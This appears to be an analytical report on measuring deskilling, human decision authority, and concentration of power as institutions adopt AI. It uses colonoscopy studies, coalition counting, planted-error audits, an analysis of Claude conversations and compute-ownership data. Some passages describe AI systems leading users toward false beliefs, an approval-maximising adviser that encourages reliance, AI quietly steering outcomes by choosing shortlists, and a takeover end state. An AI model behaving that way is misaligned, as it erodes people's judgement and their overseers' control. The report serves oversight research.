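n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

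where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.28 and 0.25, this gives 7.84 × 0.3891 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,390 cases before AI and another 3,390 after. At the rate they were working before AI, the four Polish centres would have needed about 13 months for each period.

At its actual size, the Polish study had only about a one in four chance of detecting a three-point fall. A measured fall had to be about four and a half points or more to be statistically significant, so if the true loss were three points, any study of this size that detected it would overestimate it.

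Small studies can also miss a real loss. Pedersen and colleagues first planned for 688 cases per phase to detect a rise from 30 to 35 per cent, but the formula above gives about 1,375. They later enlarged the study, but neither group of doctors reached 1,375 cases in any phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28 per cent to about 23. The finding of "no significant change" therefore does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

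The disability agency would face the same difficulty. To detect a three-point fall from a similar starting rate, each of its 40 caseworkers would have to decide about 85 test files in each period. Testing the same people both times on files of matched difficulty reduces the number of files needed, because differences between people no longer add noise to the comparison. Even so, a single office should expect to detect only large losses, and offices that want to detect smaller ones will have to pool their results.

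### What experiments add

Experiments can assign AI at random, which rules out most of the alternative explanations for the colonoscopy studies' results, but they are usually short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had a chatbot that had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, and the control group solved 74 per cent.

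That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could solve three without knowing any arithmetic. Exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. The second experiment screened everyone with an unassisted test at the start, and the gap shrank, with the AI group at 71 per cent and the control group at 77. In the third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

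Other experiments have had mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it. In contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that 211 students' unaided test scores rose after they had access to AI and mostly stayed higher a week later. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI helped people play a board game better, but after it was removed they did about as well as people who had never had it. They still rated their success in the unassisted round more highly than the other group did, which is a good reason to measure competence with tests instead of self-ratings.

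How people use the AI may explain much of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also links later performance more closely to how much people reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted only answers may have differed from the start. A trial with about a thousand school students, which Fan describes, provides better evidence. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam than students without AI, while a version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss.

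A low score can also reflect less effort rather than less skill. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount however well they did, and in the first experiment those who had used AI skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent in the control group. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people withheld judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI, but only 1 per cent when AI advice appeared automatically, even though the advice was almost always wrong. Rewarding accuracy made people more accurate, and the experimenters concluded that AI changes "willingness, not capacity". Testers should therefore reward correct answers, and offer the same reward when measuring the baseline.

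### Skills lost, skills never learned and skills nobody needs

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, too short for anyone to lose a skill built up over years, so they show more about how people learn. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, where people lose an ability they already have, from never-skilling, where AI does the work that would have helped them develop it. It adds mis-skilling, where people learn the AI's mistakes.

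Deskilling and never-skilling need different baselines. Testing experienced caseworkers before and after they start using AI can reveal deskilling. The same comparison fails for trainees, who will probably improve from a low starting point even if the tool slows their learning. They need to be compared with earlier trainees at the same stage, so an agency should keep old training assessments and test new trainees on some of the same case files. AI may also help trainees learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors.

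Some losses of skill do no harm. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who spend less effort scanning every frame may put that effort into exposing more of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation. In their view, it becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is missing, degraded or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it.

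It may not matter if the agency's caseworkers can no longer calculate payments by hand, as long as another program can check the sums. But if they no longer know the eligibility rules, nobody can tell when the tool has applied one wrongly. An analyst can work out which skills need testing by listing the tool's plausible errors and identifying the ones that a person would have to catch.

A person who passes a test without the AI may still miss the AI's mistakes when using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone but 39 per cent with the AI. They still had the ability to see these cancers but used it less when the AI flagged nothing.

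### From individuals to institutions

Averaging individual scores can mislead about whether an institution is losing competence. An institution can become less competent without anyone in it losing skill, if experienced people leave and nobody replaces them. It can also stay competent while most of its staff lose skill, if a few well-practised people can take over.

The most direct measure is how many staff can do each critical task unaided. The count should cover each role separately, because a shortage in one role can hold up everything else, and a total headcount can hide it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an example from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by about 60 per cent and its reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make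 decisions, grew by only 32 per cent.

How many capable people an institution needs depends on how quickly it can train more. In Gan and Gan's framework, future capacity is what remains of today's capacity plus any training that has taken effect. If an institution loses 10 per cent of its capacity each period and new training takes four periods to count, it must start with 1.372 times what it needs, because three periods of loss leave only 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent. Suppose the disability agency needs 20 caseworkers who can work alone during an outage, loses a tenth of them each year and takes four years to train new ones. It would need about 28 today. The 22 who passed the test in year five would look like enough, but only 16 would remain before the first new trainees were ready.

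Better AI can make the loss of competence worse. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With the weakest automated checker in the model, the organisation detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. With the best checker, the organisation detects 99.3 per cent while the checker works but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails, because it no longer finds routine practice worth the cost. These figures come from the model's assumptions, but they show why a good record with AI is poor evidence of readiness to work without it.

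A drill measures how long it takes to restore manual work. The agency could turn the tool off for a week in one office, with another office ready to take urgent claims. It would record how many files staff completed each day, how many they got right and how long they took to reach a minimum acceptable rate. It should also note what stopped them, since the cause may be a missing form or a password only the supplier has. Repeating the drill each year would show whether recovery was getting slower.

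Some regulators already require practice, as Gan and Gan describe. To stay active, US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Because practice doesn't guarantee competence, reactor operators also take an annual operating test. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often they did.

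A fall in the number of training posts gives earlier warning, because a shortage of new staff appears years before a shortage of experts. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) treats entry-level jobs as the way professions renew their expertise. It cites a 16 per cent relative fall in employment between October 2022 and September 2025 among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fall is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure competence. Young people may be learning the work elsewhere, and those who still have such jobs may spend their days approving AI output. A more useful count would include only jobs in which people regularly do the work themselves and get corrections from someone who knows it.

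Reliance on contractors, an issue at Boeing and NASA long before current AI, can make an institution look more capable than it is. The agency should list the tasks that only a supplier's staff can do, including explaining or correcting the tool's decisions, and run part of the drill without help from those staff. Using contractors can be reasonable, but it becomes a weakness if they can leave or raise their prices and the agency no longer knows enough to judge their work or replace them.

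Very little direct evidence shows that AI has reduced the competence of whole institutions. The accounting firm's loss is a single case involving older software. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), researchers at a workshop asked a couple of radiation-treatment planners to make a plan from scratch without AI. They described the result as deskilling but called the exercise informal. Even for individual doctors, Sánchez's review found only the Polish study directly testing skill after exposure to AI, though it missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies. Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of their evidence isolates the effect of reduced practice on later checking or shows how long retraining takes. They propose following the same organisations over time, recording who still does which work and repeatedly testing whether those people can detect errors without the AI.

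## Finding out who really makes the decisions

Staff can keep all their skills and still stop making decisions. At the disability agency, the law may require a caseworker to decide each claim, and a caseworker's name may be on every letter. But if the caseworkers approve whatever the tool recommends, its output determines the results. The job titles and signatures stay the same, so an analyst can't use them to find out whose agreement an outcome really depends on.

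### Counting decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, a US research organisation, offer a precise way to describe this shift. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A decisive coalition is a group of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

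*A toric approach to social choice theory* (2026) explains that if adding a voter never turns a winning group into a losing one, the minimal coalitions (winning groups that would lose if any member left) fully describe a voting system. A voter who belongs to no minimal coalition is a "dummy player", whose vote can never change the result.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. They also identify three ways AI can reduce people's collective influence. An organisation can remove people from decisions, give AI systems decision-making power of their own, or let AI systems shape which options people get to consider.

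Suppose a panel of five officials awards a city's grants by majority vote. Any three can decide a grant, and there are ten ways to choose three from five, so the panel has ten minimal coalitions, all human. The city then replaces two officials with AI systems that vote.

| Members of the minimal coalition | Number of coalitions |
|---|---|
| Three officials | 1 |
| Two officials and one AI system | 6 |
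| One official and two AI systems | 3 |

There are still ten minimal coalitions with three members each, but only one is all human. The officials can now win without an AI system's vote only if all three agree.

If the city had cut the two posts instead, any two of the three remaining officials could settle a matter, which would give three minimal coalitions of two humans each. An analyst would have to track the size of the coalitions to detect the cut and their composition to detect the replacement.

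These counts treat the voters as independent, but two copies of the same model may always vote the same way. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) describes the Banzhaf index, which can show how much this matters. A voter's index is the share of all possible combinations of the other voters that lose without that voter but win with them. On the original panel, each official's share is 6 of 16 combinations, or 37.5 per cent. If the two AI systems always vote together, they act as one voter with two votes. Their joint share is then 6 of 8 combinations (75 per cent), and each official's falls to 2 of 8 (25 per cent).

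Suppose one of the three officials also follows the AI systems every time. That official and the AI systems together have three of the five votes, so they win every decision. The other two officials have become dummy players, even though most of the panel is still human.

This panel has reached what Moon and Boudreaux call the end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They offer it as a reference point for judging how close an institution has come to irreversible loss. But the description also fits some healthy arrangements. If five officials must all agree, they too form a single minimal coalition, because no smaller group can decide anything. So the number of coalitions means little unless the analyst also knows who is in them.

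In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The drills described earlier would help test this.

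They also suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions when the stakes are high. The grants panel could require at least two officials on every winning side, which would rule out the three coalitions that have only one. This would not solve the problem of the official who always follows the AI, because that official would still count as a human vote.

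The arithmetic is easy for a small panel, but each extra voter doubles the number of combinations. Five voters can form 32 groups, and 30 voters can form more than a billion. A greater difficulty is that many decisions have no fixed list of voters. A disability claim may pass through the tool, a caseworker, a supervisor and a finance office that sets targets. The analyst has to judge which of these can really block or change the outcome, and two analysts could reasonably disagree. The analyst should at least record the list used, so that next year's count is comparable.

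### When AI chooses the options

The third route is the hardest to notice because the AI never votes. Suppose the city brings back all five officials, but an AI system picks the shortlist from 200 applications. An application can win only if the AI shortlists it and three officials then vote for it, so each of the ten minimal coalitions consists of the AI and three officials. The AI can veto any application, which no official can do alone. Someone who looks only at the final vote will miss this and again count ten minimal coalitions, all human.

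By this count, people have less independent control than they did on the panel with two AI voters, where three officials could still win without an AI vote. An analyst who ignored the shortlisting stage would have found no change.

Sometimes the shortlist alone can determine the winner. Suppose the choice is between a library, a park and a clinic, and the five officials rank them like this:

| Officials | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
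|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Two | Park | Clinic | Library |
| One | Clinic | Library | Park |

A majority prefers the library to the park, a majority prefers the park to the clinic, and a majority prefers the clinic to the library. The AI can make any of the three win by choosing which two to shortlist, even though people cast all the votes and vote sincerely. When preferences don't form a loop like this, the AI can still change the result by leaving out the project that would have won.

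Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes, because people don't know about the options that the AI excluded. The city could test for it by having an official make a second shortlist from the full pool without seeing the AI's. The panel would then vote on a merged list that doesn't show where each application came from. If the panel often chose applications that the AI had left out, the AI's shortlist would be changing the results. Two officials would also produce different shortlists, so the city needs to measure how often the winner changes when one official's shortlist replaces another's, and use that as a baseline.

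The city could also let any three officials add an application to the shortlist. This would formally restore ten all-human coalitions. To find out whether these coalitions can act in practice, an analyst would check whether officials can search the full pool and how often they add anything.

Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) have already built a benchmark that scores AI assistants on six dimensions of support for a user's agency, using AI to simulate users' queries and evaluate the answers. But one city might use an assistant to summarise applications while another uses the same assistant to reject them, so an audit would need to examine both the assistant and its role in the decision.

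### Override rates and planted errors

In many institutions, the AI only makes recommendations, which a person must approve. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject or change. An organisation can usually calculate it from its own logs, but the result is easy to misread. For example, suppose two hypothetical offices each review 1,000 recommendations.

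| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 180 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions that reach claimants | 2 | 162 |

Both offices have an override rate of 1.8 per cent. Office A has a good tool and attentive reviewers, while Office B has a poor tool and reviewers who approve almost everything. The table assumes that nobody rejects a correct recommendation. Without that assumption, the relationship is

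override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and f is the share of correct ones that they reject. One known number can't determine three unknown ones. Trends have the same problem: a falling override rate could mean that the tool is improving or that the reviewers are paying less attention.

Planted errors can distinguish between these explanations. A tester adds files with recommendations known to be wrong to the normal queue and records how many the reviewers reject, which measures d directly. With 20 planted files, Office A's reviewers should catch about 18 and Office B's about two. Dividing the override rate by the catch rate gives a rough estimate of the tool's error rate, which is 2 per cent in Office A and 18 per cent in Office B. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts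 images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Twenty files are enough to tell these two offices apart. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Office A's catch rate runs from about 68 to 99 per cent, and for Office B's from about 1 to 32 per cent. Detecting a smaller difference, such as a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 50 per cent, would take about 90 planted files in each period, by the formula used earlier for colonoscopies.

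The errors should be ones that a careful reviewer would catch. The agency can check this by first giving the same files to experienced staff, with plenty of time and no AI recommendation. If they also miss an error, either it is probably too hard to find or the office has lost the skill to find it. If they catch it easily but reviewers approve it in the normal queue, the likelier causes are haste and deference to the tool. The breast-screening readers described earlier, who missed more cancers when the AI flagged nothing, show how large the difference between the two kinds of review can be.

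A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the tester must also measure how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. A senior panel can estimate this by rechecking a random sample of overrides and approvals. Staff should know that the agency runs these tests, but they shouldn't be able to recognise the test files. Knowing about the tests may still make staff more careful than usual, and frequent planted errors would teach them to expect mistakes. The test files should use closed or invented claims, and someone must remove them before a decision goes out.

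It also helps to track what happens after a reviewer catches an error. If supervisors routinely reverse overrides to meet a target, an office could have a high catch rate and still follow the tool's output. The share of planted errors that would have led to a corrected decision is therefore a more useful measure than the catch rate.

Time per review is an easier check, and it is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short. If nobody can read a 30-page file in under five minutes, a reviewer who approves it after 40 seconds did not read it all. A long review proves less, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Reviewers may also have too little time because of their workload, which needs to be measured separately.

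None of this covers decisions that never reach a reviewer. Suppose the agency still has people review every claim, but the tool starts choosing which claimants to investigate for fraud. The override rate won't change, although the tool has gained power over claimants. The agency therefore needs a list of every decision the tool makes without review, updated whenever the software changes.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

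The largest body of evidence on people handing judgement to AI comes from private conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. At the time, two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment.

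The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the AI leads someone towards false beliefs, for example by agreeing that the government is following them. In value judgement distortion, the person hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether their partner is a bad person. In action distortion, they hand over decisions or actions that should express their own values. In one example from the paper, a person asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest and gets one that doesn't reflect what they think.

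The researchers usually couldn't see what users truly valued or what they did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger Claude model then rated each remaining conversation on every scale as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they made up roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have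 about 76,000 with severe reality distortion.

To validate the classifier, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales covered the distortions, and four covered conditions that may make them more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. The larger model matched 74 per cent of the 350 ratings exactly and was within one level on 96 per cent. This agreement reasonably supports broad comparisons, such as the one between relationships and software, but it is weaker support for the exact rate of severe cases, because moderate and severe are only one level apart.

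Small error rates also matter more when events are rare. The study found about 76 severe cases of reality distortion per 100,000 conversations. If the process had wrongly rated 50 ordinary conversations per 100,000 as severe, most of those cases would be false, and a check on 50 conversations would be too small to reveal the error. The process can also miss cases. When the researchers tested the first filter on 5,000 conversations, it removed nearly 12 per cent of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

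To look for a trend, the researchers used a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift in topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was spread over several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may have given them fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not separate these possible causes.

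Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements, often with regret, but people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved. An organisation that monitors its AI tools through satisfaction surveys could therefore see scores rise as people give up more of their own judgement. Anthropic adds that users mostly asked what to do and accepted the answer, rather than being passive victims of manipulation.

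These findings concern individuals, and adding them up wouldn't show who controls an institution. Each rating covers one conversation, so it can't show whether the user had any authority, how many colleagues asked the same question, or whether the answer changed an official decision. The sample also leaves out AI tools built into an organisation's own software, like the one at the disability agency. Even if the agency's caseworkers had used Claude, a request to summarise a medical report would probably have been rated "none", although thousands of such requests, each harmless on its own, could leave the office with no person deciding claims.

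### When handing over decisions makes people more powerful

People have always delegated, often to their own benefit. A minister with good advisers can achieve more than one who drafts every letter alone, and a translator gives a traveller more options in a foreign country. On this view, the number of decisions people hand to AI is a poor measure of whether they have lost power. *Who's in Charge?* accepts part of this argument. It does not treat deference as harmful in itself, nor the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars when people have satellite navigation. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations.

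In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most of the researchers work at Google or the research firm Gemic. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. One parent in Singapore, who had known nothing about autism support services, used AI to learn enough to judge clinicians' expertise.

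Participants reported fewer gains in their ability to deal with complex systems and institutions, and one described feeling powerless over AI's effect on society. Beacock and colleagues warn that a feeling of agency may not bring material gains or lasting ability. People also kept using AI after serious errors. One business owner continued to use a chatbot after it failed to produce a promised investor presentation ten hours before the meeting. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that the AI is serving people well.

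Formal measures of individual power try to separate helpful delegation from harmful dependence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by the number of different goals they could attain. Someone who is certain to attain any one of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of power. If using AI raises the number to 16, they have 4 bits, however much they delegate. Goals they might fail to attain count for less. At the paper's suggested setting, eight goals with a 50% chance of success each count as much as two certain ones.

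The measure combines many people's power into one total and gives more weight to those who have least, so adding one all-powerful person does not change the total. It is designed as a goal for AI systems to pursue and requires a model of how people behave and what they might want, so nobody could simply calculate it for a real town.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, addresses a narrower problem: how much power a person can lose to an AI that only gives advice. In the model, the person follows the advice a certain fraction of the time and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. That fraction can grow with use. Someone might start by asking an assistant for driving directions, find that it is usually right, and stop checking. Oberman's index of disempowerment then has three parts:

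index = value already steered away + guarantee lost − credit for a helpful adviser

The first part is how much worse earlier advice has made the person's situation. The second is how much less they could now be sure of getting if the adviser turned against them. The credit reflects how much better the real adviser is than that worst case.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a good option worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and alone would pick the good one every time. If they start following advice 30 per cent of the time, their guaranteed average falls by 0.3 to 0.7, because a hostile adviser could send them to the bad option on those occasions. If the adviser always recommends the good option, the credit is also 0.3 and the index is zero. This partly answers the objection, since the index does not count delegation as a loss when it serves the person well. But the index can also stay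 at zero while dependence grows, so anyone using it should report the lost guarantee separately.

Oberman also shows why a single test before launch can mislead. In one worked example, an adviser that maximises its users' approval gains nothing by encouraging reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does gain in sessions of 16. The threshold depends on the numbers Oberman chose, but a tester who used only short sessions could miss behaviour that appears in longer ones.

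The model does not cover people who use advice to form their own plan, which is often the most valuable use. It also leaves out the decline of unassisted skill, and it describes one person and one adviser rather than a whole institution.

That last limit matters because officials often delegate power that they hold on other people's behalf. A caseworker may be glad to hand difficult claims to the tool, but the claimants never agreed to this. An analyst should therefore test whether the people entitled to direct the agency still can, as well as whether staff feel more capable. Suppose parliament relaxes the rule on back pain. The analyst can run a set of old claims through the new process and check whether the right ones now succeed. If they don't, and only the supplier knows how to change the tool, the agency has delegated a power that it can't take back by itself.

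## Measuring concentration of power and dependence on shared systems

A supplier that the disability agency can't replace has some power over it. If every agency in the country relies on that supplier, the supplier has power over the whole benefits system, and one flaw in its tool can cause the same wrong decisions everywhere. The flaw would do damage even if the supplier never tried to use its power, so an analyst needs to measure the supplier's power and the agencies' shared dependence separately.

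### Deciding what to count

People who say that AI is concentrating power may have different things in mind, and each calls for different data.

| What the analyst counts | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who could train and run large systems | Owners rent many of their chips to others |
| Models | How many organisations can build strong systems | Whether anyone uses them |
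| Revenue | Whom customers pay | Models that people use for free |
| Access to the strongest systems | Who has abilities that others lack | Models that companies keep to themselves |
| Influence over the state | Who can change public decisions | What the government would have done anyway |

A company's share of computing power can differ greatly depending on whether we count the chips it owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI rents almost all of its computing power, so it would barely appear in a list of chip owners. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute (the combined computing power of AI chips) at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI divisions of Google and Meta were probably using less than half. Both owners and renters have some power, because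 an owner can refuse to renew a contract and a renter decides what runs on the chips.

The use of compute can also become concentrated while its ownership stays the same. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's compute and expand their supply a third faster than the world does. Their share would double in two and a half years, and if they rented the extra chips from existing owners, the ownership figures could stay the same.

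### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the combined share of the k largest actors. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all actors. With shares in per cent, it runs from near 0, when many small actors divide the total, to 10,000, when one actor has everything. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same score, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal actors. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. It is 0 when all actors have the same share and approaches 1 when one of many actors has almost everything.

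Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, is above 1,800, as Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*. If the five companies had equal shares of 14.2 per cent, they would add only 5 × 14.2², or about 1,008 points, to the HHI. The same calculation for early 2024 gives 794.

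The five shares are unequal. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned roughly 25 per cent, which contributes 625 points. If the other four companies split their combined 46 per cent equally, the five would contribute 1,154. Even if just three companies owned the remaining 29 per cent in equal parts, the total would only be about 1,434.

The result changes again if the analyst counts countries instead of companies. All five companies are American, so the United States has a share of at least 71 per cent and contributes at least 5,041 points. An analyst worried about one government controlling access should use the country figure, though the company figure is probably better for judging whether one company could dictate prices. The analyst should choose between them before seeing the data.

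Another weakness of the Gini coefficient is that it depends on how many small actors the analyst includes. If five companies each own a fifth of the chips, the Gini coefficient among them is 0. If the analyst adds 95 companies that own none, it rises to 0.95. The HHI is 2,000 in both cases.

Epoch's data also have limits. They cover chips from five manufacturers, and Epoch compares chip types by maximum rated speed, which can differ from real performance. The estimate for Chinese companies, just over 5 per cent, leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power the companies rent abroad. Epoch thinks smuggling is unlikely to come close to closing the gap, but small quarterly changes in that share deserve caution.

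Chips are only one layer of the industry. Akimitsu calculates the HHI for many of the others, using figures from 2024 to 2026:

| Layer | Counted by | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | Company | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | Company | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Company | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | Country | 9,804 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | Company | about 10,000 |

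Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the least concentrated layers. Part of the contrast arises because minerals are counted by country and models by company. Models look concentrated too when counted by country. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample and American ones released 68, which gives an HHI of about 4,000. But packaging and printing machines, which are also counted by company, still score far higher than models. The figure for model use is the least reliable in the table because it comes from a single platform that routes users' requests to different models.

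### Mapping who depends on whom

Market shares show little about who depends on whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to record those links directly. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google for each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or owned whom from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

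The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. They confirmed every detail of 45, found an error in one and could not check the other four. This suggests that the language model read the documents accurately, but the check can't show how many relationships the documents left out.

A small group dominates by most of the paper's measures. The best-connected tenth of companies account for 80 per cent of all links, and the Gini coefficient is 0.835. For AI compute and hardware, these figures rise to 85.5 per cent and 0.881. But the HHI for compute and hardware is only 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the scale used above. Judged against the 1,800 threshold, the AI hardware business would look highly competitive.

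That comparison would be a mistake, because the shares are of reported relationships, not sales. The map counts each relationship once for every month in which it appears, so a chip order worth billions counts the same as a small trial. Each relationship also counts towards both the supplier's share and the customer's, so a supplier with a complete monopoly would have a share of only half, which gives an HHI near 0.25. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. That firm alone would give its market an HHI of at least 7,396 on the 10,000-point scale, or about 0.74. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that an index weighted by revenue would probably be higher than theirs.

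They also report that concentration has been rising, but that depends on the measure used. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share trend upwards, but so does the reciprocal of the HHI, which means that the HHI is falling and that concentration by that measure is too. All three trends could be real if many small companies joined the network while its most active group grew larger.

The map is more useful for finding possible chokepoints, meaning suppliers that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. Cen and colleagues sorted the network into clusters of organisations that share many of the same partners, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. They reasoned that the failure of an organisation with many outside partners would affect many parts of the industry. Google had the most outside partners, with 574, followed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and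 Anthropic.

This count can miss suppliers with few customers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, yet it isn't among the top ten bridges for AI compute because it sells to only a handful of chipmakers. Everyone else depends on it indirectly. An analyst looking for chokepoints should trace each supply chain back to its source and ask how long it would take to replace the supplier at each step.

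Using public documents introduces further biases. Private deals are missing, and companies have more reason to publicize new partnerships than to announce that they have ended. The searches were in English, ran from San Francisco and started from model developers, so coverage is thinner further up the supply chain. About 80 per cent of the links appear in only one document. Information about a link can be inaccurate even when many documents cover it. The map has 31 documents on Nvidia's investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and the amounts in them range from roughly $20 billion to "up to $100 billion".

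### Does concentration prove power?

Many economists would object to inferring power from any of these numbers. Akimitsu summarises their case, citing Shapiro, Syverson and others. A company may have a large market share because its product is better, and it may still lose customers as soon as it raises prices. Measured concentration also depends on how the analyst defines the market. One study Akimitsu cites found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014.

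Akimitsu replies that the objection loses force when buyers have no substitute. Nobody can print the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, which leaves little room to argue about the boundaries of that market. The danger may also be losing an input altogether, rather than paying more for it. A rise in an input's price raises the product's cost roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about 0.1 per cent to the chip's cost, but without gallium nobody could make the chip at all. China placed gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024.

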